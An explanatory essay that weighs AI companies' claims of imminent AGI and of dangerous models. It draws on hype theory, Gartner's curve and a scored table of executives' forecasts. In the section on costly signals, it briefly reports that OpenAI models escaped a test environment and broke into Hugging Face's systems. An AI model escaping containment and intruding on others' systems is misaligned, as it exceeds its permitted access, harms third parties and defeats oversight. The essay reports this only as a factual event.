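# AI companies' claims of imminent AGI and of models too dangerous to release: record, incentives and assessment

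## What do AI companies claim, and when is a claim hype?

In early September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI was launching GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk rating in its own safety rules.

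AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ in ways that matter. The few companies that train the most capable models are called frontier AI companies. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. For some years these companies have made two kinds of public claim. In an imminence claim, a company says that AGI, or something as powerful under another name, has arrived or is a few years away. In a danger claim, a company says that its own model could cause serious harm if people misused it, or if the company released it at all.

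Claims that AGI is imminent are often vague about dates. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects several of them. In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI this powerful could come as early as 2026, or much later.

Danger claims can be much more specific. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the rating "Critical". A model earns it if, without human help, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for writing attacks on known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from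 20 more recent ones in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

A claim that a model is too dangerous to release sounds like an admission, but like a claim that AGI is imminent, it implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. A model that can break into hardened systems is valuable to anyone who has to protect such systems, and OpenAI planned to offer those abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more security teams through an access programme, Daybreak Blue. Some critics understandably suspect that OpenAI is using fear to sell its product, but the two flaws in V8 exist regardless of its motives.

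### Belief, profit and truth

Hype is promotion that raises expectations above what the available evidence supports. This definition doesn't require the speaker to be insincere or motivated by money, though people usually imply both when they use the word.

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT and its rivals became a sensation. He read the web pages of six chatbots, posts and interviews by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He defines hype as a social dynamic that arises when promoters opportunistically exaggerate a promise of value, and the promise is staged emotionally and circulated. He argues that these promoters, whom he calls hypers, do not exactly lie. They bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that they do not care whether what they say is true. Bareis adds that someone always profits,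 even when the hype subsides, because the money goes to other people rather than disappearing.

Part of this is clearly right and useful. A chief executive cannot create hype alone, because journalists and users have to pass the promise on, and they often enjoy doing so. But reading websites and interviews can show only that a statement was exaggerated, not that the speaker was indifferent to the truth, since a true believer would have written much the same web page. And if someone always profits from hype, profit doesn't help us recognise it, because someone usually profits from sober and accurate claims too.

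So it pays to ask separately whether the speaker believes the claim, whether the speaker profits from it, and whether it is true. Any answer to one of these is compatible with any answer to the others. Take a single claim, "this model can break into well-defended networks", and eight imaginary speakers:

| Believes it? | Profits? | True? | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A chief executive with sound tests and paying customers |
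| Yes | Yes | No | A founder who mistakes one lucky demonstration for a general ability and raises money on it |
| Yes | No | Yes | An engineer who resigns and gives up her shares to warn about a real danger |
| Yes | No | No | An engineer who does the same because of a faulty test |
| No | Yes | Yes | A salesman who thinks he is exaggerating and is not |
| No | Yes | No | A fraudster with a staged demonstration |
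| No | No | Yes | A press officer on a fixed salary who privately, and wrongly, doubts the script |
| No | No | No | A press officer on the same salary who doubts it and is right |

Whether the claim is hype depends on what evidence existed when the speaker made it, so none of the three columns settles the question. A company that announces such a model before anybody has tested it is hyping, even if a test confirms the announcement a month later. A claim based on careful tests that later prove mistaken is wrong but not hype.

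The most common mistake is to confuse whether a company profits from a claim, whether the person making it believes it, and whether it is true. A company's profit motive is a good reason to check its claim, but does not show that the claim is false. The opposite mistake is to accept a claim because the engineer making it gave up her shares. Her sacrifice is good evidence that she believes the claim, but rather weak evidence that her test was sound.

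### Gartner's curve

People who call an AI claim hype often have a particular shape in mind: expectations shoot up, crash, and then recover to something sensible. The shape comes from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. Its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first "hype cycle" in 1995, and Gartner has turned the idea into a line of annual reports. The vertical axis measures expectations. The horizontal axis is time, over which the technology is supposed to prove its value. Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), a Chinese-language report on AI that comes with an English guide to the method, divides the curve into five phases:

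1. **Innovation Trigger.** A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations.** Use grows, but there is still more hype than proof.
3. **Trough of Disillusionment.** The excitement wears off as early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment.** Early adopters begin to see benefits, and others work out how to fit the technology to their own organisations.
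5. **Plateau of Productivity.** Benefits become widespread and the technology goes mainstream.

Gartner says technologies usually take three to five years to move through its hype cycle, but concedes that some "fall off along the way". Because the cycle allows for dropouts, it is hard to prove wrong until someone counts them.

Several people have tested the hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found mismatches with what Gartner had reported. They still thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with this model. Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner curve for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle, as quoted in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*.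 He suggests that people think it does because they remember the past as a story of early folly and later success. *The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites contrary evidence from a 2020 study by Kaivo-oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which passed through all five stages. This is hard to reconcile with a figure of one in five. Some of the gap may come from how researchers choose technologies, since a sample drawn from those now in wide use will include few that failed in the trough. Researchers may also differ in how readily they accept an uneven curve as fitting the five stages. The 151 technologies did not include generative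 AI, which produces text, images or code.

Gartner has placed AI on its hype cycle year after year. In June 2024 it judged that generative AI had passed the peak and in most cases had yet to deliver the business value investors expected, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. By October 2026, Gartner (2026) found that investment remained strong but returns were uneven. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expected companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls.

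All these figures concern what buyers get out of AI, while imminence claims and danger claims are about what the models can do. The two can diverge. A bank may scrap its agent project because the bills were too high in the same month that the underlying model improves. Gartner itself notes that worries about generative AI have moved from the capability of models to the reliability of applications and the return on investment. So neither a trough nor a plateau on Gartner's curve would settle whether Brockman is right.

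### How a promise turns into an obligation

Some researchers who study science and technology examine the effects of promises, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, describe its subject as the "performative force" of expectations. A statement about the future changes what people do today, and so changes the future.

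Roughly, the process begins when a company promises a technology. Investors, engineers and governments commit money and reputation because they believe the promise or fear that their rivals do. The company must then deliver what was at first optional, because investors want a return, new staff want the project they joined for, and partners have signed contracts that assume success. The money runs out before the company delivers, so it makes another promise to raise more, perhaps with a larger prize or a nearer date, and the process repeats with more at stake.

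In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde describe hydrogen cars as caught in a waiting game, in which nobody moves until somebody else does. Carmakers do not want to build cars that drivers cannot refuel, and nobody wants to build filling stations for cars that do not exist. Hype can break the deadlock. Bakker and Budde found that in the hydrogen case it set off two races, one to develop the technology and one to voice the highest expectations, and that disappointment followed. Hype may therefore not be pure opportunism, since some exaggeration may be needed to get several cautious parties to move at once. However, the second race rewards whoever promises most.

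Promises of AGI have attracted investment that funded further advances in AI, and most of this cycle can be traced. Belsunces Gonçalves recounts that Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, with AGI among its aims, and that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, came between the two deals. Fried reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a Stargate site in Texas. Brockman announced the AGI era at Astra's launch. Money raised on the promise of powerful AI had bought the machines that produced more powerful AI. Hydrogen went through the same cycle with a very different technological result, so the cycle itself cannot be a sign that a promise is empty.

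If the account is right, forecasts should grow bolder when companies need money. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the shifting dates often reflect funding cycles and competition, but he does not compare the dates of the forecasts with the dates of the funding rounds. Until someone does, the link is a plausible conjecture.

### Deep hype

Most hype is short-lived because people soon try the product and see whether it does what was promised. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype about AGI is different, and he coined the term "deep hype" for it. Deep hype is long-term overpromising about the transformation of a whole civilisation. It rests on so many uncertainties that hardly anyone can check it in the present.

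Belsunces Gonçalves counts nine uncertainties. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come, and how it would earn money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, the balance of power between states, human survival, and ethics. The promise is hard to refute because promoters can use one uncertainty to explain away a failure on another. If a date passes without AGI, they can say the date was only an estimate. If a system disappoints, they can say it was not AGI yet, and if nobody finds a profitable use, they can say the real uses lie ahead. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts AGI, which is vague and general, with insulin, whose narrow purpose makes a failure plain to see and hard to recover from.

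He uses the phrase "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined things that scenarios, prototypes and technical papers present with the authority of science, so that the audience does not take them for fiction. The visible success of chatbots makes AGI seem more credible, though it would be a far larger achievement and does not yet exist. Predictions of doom, like predictions of abundance, can make AGI look unavoidable and its developers look like the people who should be in charge of it. On his reading, these fictions benefit venture capital and a politics hostile to democratic regulation.

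This account is convincing as a description of undated and undefined promises, but it has problems as a general verdict on AI companies' claims. His evidence consists of statements he selected from prominent figures, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. A true forecast of a slow and enormous change would also have all the features of deep hype. Someone who correctly described the consequences of electricity in 1850 would have been vague about uses, dates and profits. If nobody can verify a promise now, that is a reason to withhold belief, but he sometimes treats it as a reason to disbelieve.

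The paper is also dated. In August 2025, Belsunces Gonçalves could describe AGI as almost entirely speculative and without roots in empirical progress. A year later, Astra was finding unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, and it had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. These results are empirical progress, whether or not one calls them AGI.

Not all the claims are deep in his sense, either. His own examples include a 2011 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The forecast has a date and a probability, and lacks only an agreed definition of AGI to be fully checkable. Danger claims are mostly shallower still, because the model already exists. For example, a competent outsider with access to Astra can find out within weeks whether it can break out of a browser's protections.

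### Cheap talk, costly signals and outside tests

Most people cannot run such a test and have to judge by what a company says and does. Two ideas from economics help. Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Every applicant at a job interview says "I'm a hard worker", including the lazy ones, so the employer learns next to nothing from it. A costly signal is an act that would be too damaging for someone who did not mean it. For example, a used-car dealer might offer two years of free repairs. The offer costs him little if the car is sound, but if he knows that the gearbox is failing, he will not make it because he would lose money on the sale. The buyer learns something from the guarantee only if the repair bill would be much bigger for a dishonest dealer than for an honest one.

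"Welcome to the AGI era" commits OpenAI to almost nothing, since Brockman tied it to no definition and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Critical rating commits the company to more. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model at the lower "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it, which adds work and delay. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It also paused certain training, some of it for Astra, for two weeks after other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the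 week of Astra's launch, so the lost time probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

The delay is better evidence than a press release that OpenAI took its own warning seriously, but it doesn't show that the warning was correct. Even as evidence of belief, it has limits. OpenAI wrote the rulebook, its own leaders make up the group that advises on it, and the company is the source for the length of the pause. After an embarrassing break-in, OpenAI also had reason to repair its training systems whatever it thought of Astra.

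Checking whether a claim is true requires tests, which are usually reported in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among many other things, how well the model resists attempts to trick it, how often it makes things up, whether it respects restrictions, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. A developer that grades its own model has a conflict of interest, so it is useful to have independent evaluation, which means tests by a body that the developer does not own or direct. The Astra card has sections on tests by two such bodies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which examines models for deceptive behaviour. Those sections take up three or four of the about seventy pages in the first nine chapters.

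Outside testing also varies in how independent it is. The testers may have had a few days with the model or several months, with the safeguards on or off, and they may or may not need the developer's consent to publish their findings. Readers can't learn any of this from a system card that states only that an outside group tested the model.

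## How have forecasts of human-level AI turned out?

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. In the same passage, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people do. Simon wrote the lecture with Allen Newell, with whom he had already built a program that found proofs of theorems and later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

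A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than Simon predicted, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. It is harder to say when his prediction about an important theorem came true, because people can disagree about what counts as important. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, certainly counts, and it was proved with AI in November 2026. Simon never conceded much. In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is reasonable if he predicted only that computers would one day do these things, but he had said "within ten years" four times.

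People who collect failed forecasts usually also include one that Simon made in 1960 and one that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, supposedly made in 1970. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources for both. Simon did write that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as those that need flexible handling of rough surroundings. This is too generous to Simon, since a worker can have a comparative advantage at something while being worse than the machine at everything. Simon claimed that machines would be technically capable of any work but that it would not pay to give them all of it, and by 1980 they were nowhere near capable of it.

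The Minsky quotation may be fiction. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and was still calling the quotation made up in the 1990s. Darrach was not a careful reporter. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the machine could roam the moon for months when, by one historian's account, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Minsky did write in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That forecast was vaguer and allowed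 more time, but it also failed.

The famous forecasters were not typical, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, only 27% said computers would reach the level of an adult human within 20 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50 years, or until after 2022.

AI research lost funding when results disappointed, though historians disagree about how much and when. In 1966 an official report found no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific texts, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Around 1973, after a report by James Lighthill, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and the Pentagon's research agency also cut back. Yet Nils Nilsson, who had helped to lead the Shakey project, remembered 1975 to 1985 as a boom. The boom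 was mostly in expert systems, programs that do one specialised job for a business. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as something they might soon see.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single year. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the forecast was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed were much like the rest. That range is soon enough to make the forecaster's work matter, but distant enough that nobody will check the prediction before the forecaster retires. They also tested whether experts tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

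Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert made it, and several people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The samples are small, but AGI researchers seem more inclined than other AI researchers to think general AI is near.

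### What company leaders have predicted

The heads of AI companies now mostly forecast human-level AI within one to five years, so the dates for some of their forecasts have arrived while they are still in the job.

The Darrach example shows why the source of a quotation matters. Dario Amodei's forecasts are the easiest to check because two long interviews with him have transcripts: the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from March 2025, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods will lead to AGI, is a hostile but careful recorder of Elon Musk's forecasts. He copied out Musk's April 2024 forecast the day after Musk made it, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and compared it with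 a newer one in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, lists several more. Some of the remarks by Sam Altman and Amodei come from Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*. The latest forecasts from Google DeepMind are second-hand. The *Free Press Journal* reported Demis Hassabis's in *'It's Soon'* in October 2026, and Digg reported Shane Legg's in November.

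The table shows the status of each forecast as of early December 2026. "Too vague" means the forecast has no agreed date or test by which it could fail.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | In three years, an hour's conversation will hardly distinguish a model from "a generally well-educated human" | 2026 | Met | Patel |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Failed | Marcus |
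| Musk, April 2024 | The "sentient compute" of AI will probably exceed all humans in five years | 2029 | Too vague | Marcus |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Early 2030s | Open | Belsunces Gonçalves |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Too vague | Barfield |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" | None | Too vague | Public statement |
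| Amodei, January 2025 | "Powerful capabilities" in two to three years | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open | Remarks at Davos |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 | Open | Public statement |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Failed for code in general; about a year late at Anthropic | Council on Foreign Relations |
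| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not met | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel winners in many fields in two, three or maybe four years (70–80% confident) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI could be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 | End of 2027 | Open | Mehta |
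| Amodei, early 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" in one to three years (about 50%) | Early 2027 to early 2029 | Open | Patel |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI able to do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Open | Marcus |
| Musk, September 2026 | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 | Open | Mehta |
| Altman, September 2026 | A short-term path to superintelligence "may happen" | None | Too vague | Marcus |
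| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Open | *Free Press Journal* |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (provisionally 65%) | End of 2027 | Open | Digg |

Musk's 2024 forecast is the clearest failure. Although "smarter" is open to interpretation, Musk himself was still predicting the event in January 2026, a few weeks after the deadline.

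Elon Musk's forecast date has moved in both directions. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform people at everything between about 2030 and 2040. In 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, that he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a wager in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. By April 2024 his date was the end of 2025. Mehta describes this as a timeline that keeps shrinking, which was true until 2024. In the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026, however, the date moved 24 months later. The mathematician I. J. Good also pushed his forecast back. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994.

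Marcus writes that Musk has simply pushed the same prediction back from 2025 to 2027, which is nearly right, but the terms have also changed. The August version is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but harder because it demands superhuman performance at every digital task. A fair scorer should therefore mark the old forecast as failed and treat the August one as new. Musk did not accept Marcus's offer of a bet on either.

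Amodei has been steadier, and he often attaches probabilities. He told Patel that he was 90% sure of his "country of geniuses" within ten years and gave roughly even odds of it within one to three. When Patel suggested that some people think AGI has basically arrived, Amodei disagreed and said everyone in Washington would know if it had. But in the same interview he made an earlier forecast sound firmer than it had been. He recalled having said that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", whereas his October 2024 essay had said that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

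Amodei also made the one clearly successful forecast in the table, the 2023 forecast about conversation. Patel granted that it had come true but said he felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed that a machine able to talk like that could also automate large parts of office work, which Amodei had not said. People tend to assume that an AI system with a predicted ability will also be able to do what a person with that ability could do, but AI systems do not acquire abilities in the order people do.

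Most of Altman's statements cannot be scored as forecasts. Saying that one is confident about how to build something does not predict when it will exist, and "a few thousand days" from September 2024 will not run out until about 2030 at the earliest. In September 2026 he told an interviewer that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but that he now thought it might happen. Marcus scoffs that thirteen months earlier Altman was saying GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The two remarks are compatible, because a machine that could do anything a PhD could would still fall short of superintelligence. If Altman meant what he said, he had been too pessimistic, though people usually accuse him of being too optimistic.

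The two DeepMind founders have hardly changed their forecasts since early 2025. Hassabis said in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer", and his estimate was much shorter than in autumn 2024, when he spoke of AGI in as little as ten years. But his October 2026 forecast of two to three years falls within the window he gave in January 2025, so the expected date has stayed the same as time has passed, as it should if a forecast is on track. Legg has been even more consistent. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and fifteen years later he gives "Minimal AGI" somewhat better odds by almost the same date. How much less demanding "Minimal AGI" is depends on which definition of AGI one accepts.

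### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei's forecast about programming is the best test in the table because it had a number and a short deadline, and people later measured something close to it. He did not say whose code he meant, but he was answering a question about employment in general, so his audience would naturally have thought of programmers everywhere.

On that reading he was badly wrong. After the six months were up, The Information put the question to Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which gave the company's chief executive an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but a direct survey also suggests he was wrong. BairesDev, a software company, questioned 1,129 senior developers and 50 project managers in the third quarter of 2025.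 According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, the share of code that was "AI-assisted", a looser standard than "written by AI", averaged 23.5% among the 48% of developers who reported a share between 10 and 50%.

Whether the forecast came true for Anthropic's own code depends on the month. In autumn 2025 Amodei said that it was "absolutely true" there. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that it was not. Some teams had reached about 90%, but across the company AI wrote about 50% of merged code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into the shared codebase. The total came close to 90% only if one also counted one-off scripts and throwaway experiments.

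Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May, and Anthropic would presumably have reported 90% if it had passed it. An October securities filing, which Infobae reported that month, said Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei's forecast, not within the three to six months he predicted.

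For a few individuals the forecast came true much sooner. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Boris Cherny had not written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so he is far from a typical programmer.

Amodei's second deadline, for AI to be writing "essentially all" code after twelve months, passed in March 2026, and even Anthropic had not reached that level. He had only said "may", but a forecaster can't take credit for a bold number and then use that word to excuse a miss.

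Still, Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to more than 80% within fifteen months. Someone who dismissed the forecast in March 2025, believing AI would never write most of a serious company's software, would have been more wrong than Amodei.

Patel also questioned the significance of the 90% figure, pointing out that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the code in a sense, and nobody thinks they replaced programmers. Amodei agreed that the share of lines is "a very weak criterion". He described a progression from AI writing 90% of lines to writing all of them, then to doing 90% and later 100% of the tasks that engineers do today, including testing, setting up systems and writing memos. A 90% fall in demand for engineers would come only much later. People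 had mistaken his prediction about the first of these stages for a prediction about the last.

AI can easily write a lot of low-value code, which raises its share of all code far more than it raises useful output. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. In early 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months before. Anthropic's counts of code show a much larger increase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 and, according to the October filing, over 45 times as much in the third quarter. Unless the two figures measure different things, the amount of code merged per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months. Such a jump is a good reason not to measure progress in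 lines of code.

### How outsiders did

Companies' forecasts can look reckless compared with the opinions of academic researchers. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield contrasted this with Altman's and Amodei's optimism. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with the majority.

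The survey asked about a method, though, while the companies forecast a date. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished forecasts that treat AI as a matter of grind, meaning money and hard work, from those that assume it needs new insights. People can extrapolate the pace of grind, but nobody can schedule an insight. A forecast based on grind therefore depends on the argument that no new insight is necessary. Amodei makes that argument openly. He has believed since 2017 that computing power, data and training time matter far more than clever techniques, and at the Council on Foreign Relations he extended the trend by a few years. Most of the academics in the survey evidently doubted this reasoning.

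It has become harder to judge which side is right, because "current approaches" keep changing. From 2024 companies made large gains by adding a new step to the older method of predicting text: they rewarded models for reaching correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. This could count as either more scaling or a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's own example of a problem that only an unpredictable insight could solve was the Riemann hypothesis. They took its age as a hint that a proof was not close. The proof came fourteen years after they wrote, with AI. AGI may still need further insights, but machines may now help to supply them.

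When researchers give dates, they have tended to err on the late side, unlike the companies. The study that Musk thought too slow in 2017 predicted that AI would outperform humans at everything by 2060. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and found even odds of this by 2047. Musk's date has moved later over time, but the researchers' 2047 estimate was thirteen years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before. An estimate that changed so much in a year was never very firm.

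Professional forecasters also gave low odds to a milestone that AI has since reached. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records of predicting world events gave AI roughly a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave it about 9%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. A single result can't discredit either probability, but this one fits the researchers' pattern of moving their dates closer.

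Prominent sceptics have made forecasts that failed as clearly as Musk's. In 2022 LeCun said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 got it right within about a year. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu (2026) checked the forecasts of Zitron, a popular critic of the technology industry, who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron's forecast was about a business rather than AI's abilities, but readers often take one as evidence for the other.

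Marcus was right about the end of 2025. His September 2026 claim that AI had solved approximately none of the ten challenges he set in late 2024 is less clearly right. Some of the challenges, such as writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, require exceptional human talent, and the deadline is the end of 2027.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, offered Barfield an explanation for the gap that doesn't assume bad faith. People who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for a company betting on them. Armstrong's corrected figures show a similar split between AGI researchers and the rest of the field. The unanimity of company leaders is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they agree partly because people who disagreed took other jobs.

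### How far off, and in which direction

Four of the eighteen forecasts in the table have come due and are clear enough to score. One was correct, and the other three gave dates that were too early, as did Simon's and Minsky's forecasts. There is less evidence about the size of the errors. Anthropic took about three times as long to reach 90% as the longest period Amodei had allowed, and Deep Blue took four times as long as Simon had allowed. Musk allowed about 20 months for his 2024 forecast, and 32 have passed.

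The failure rate so far is weak grounds for tripling the time given in the next company forecast. It probably makes the companies look worse than they will in the end, because the forecasts that have come due are mainly those with the shortest deadlines, which are also the rashest. The ten that remain open include most of the cautious ones. The forecasts are also not independent, because Amodei made seven of the eighteen and Musk five. A streak of failures by one person tells us little about how forecasts by someone else, such as Hassabis, will turn out.

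People who collect forecasts also prefer spectacular failures. Marcus has good reason to keep a record of Musk's forecasts, but hardly anyone records the executives whose forecasts came true on time, and Amodei's success from 2023 is on record largely because Patel happened to be the interviewer. The older data have the same bias. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have entered the whole 1972 survey as a single prediction, so 67 mostly cautious computer scientists counted for no more than one enthusiast, while Good and Kurzweil each appeared more than once.

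With those allowances, the record supports discounting company leaders' forecasts modestly. Their recent forecasts about concrete tasks have been too early by about a year, while those of the field's founders were too early by decades. Researchers and professional forecasters have often predicted dates that were too late. The only forecast of human-level AI in the table that has failed outright is one of Musk's. The next deadline is the end of 2027, for both Musk's forecast about digital work and Legg's about "Minimal AGI". Musk stated his without qualification, while Legg gave his a 65% chance of being right.

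## What does a company mean when it says AGI has arrived?

People can check a claim that AGI is already here only against a definition, because the claim has no deadline to miss, unlike a dated forecast. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman left the definition to his listeners.

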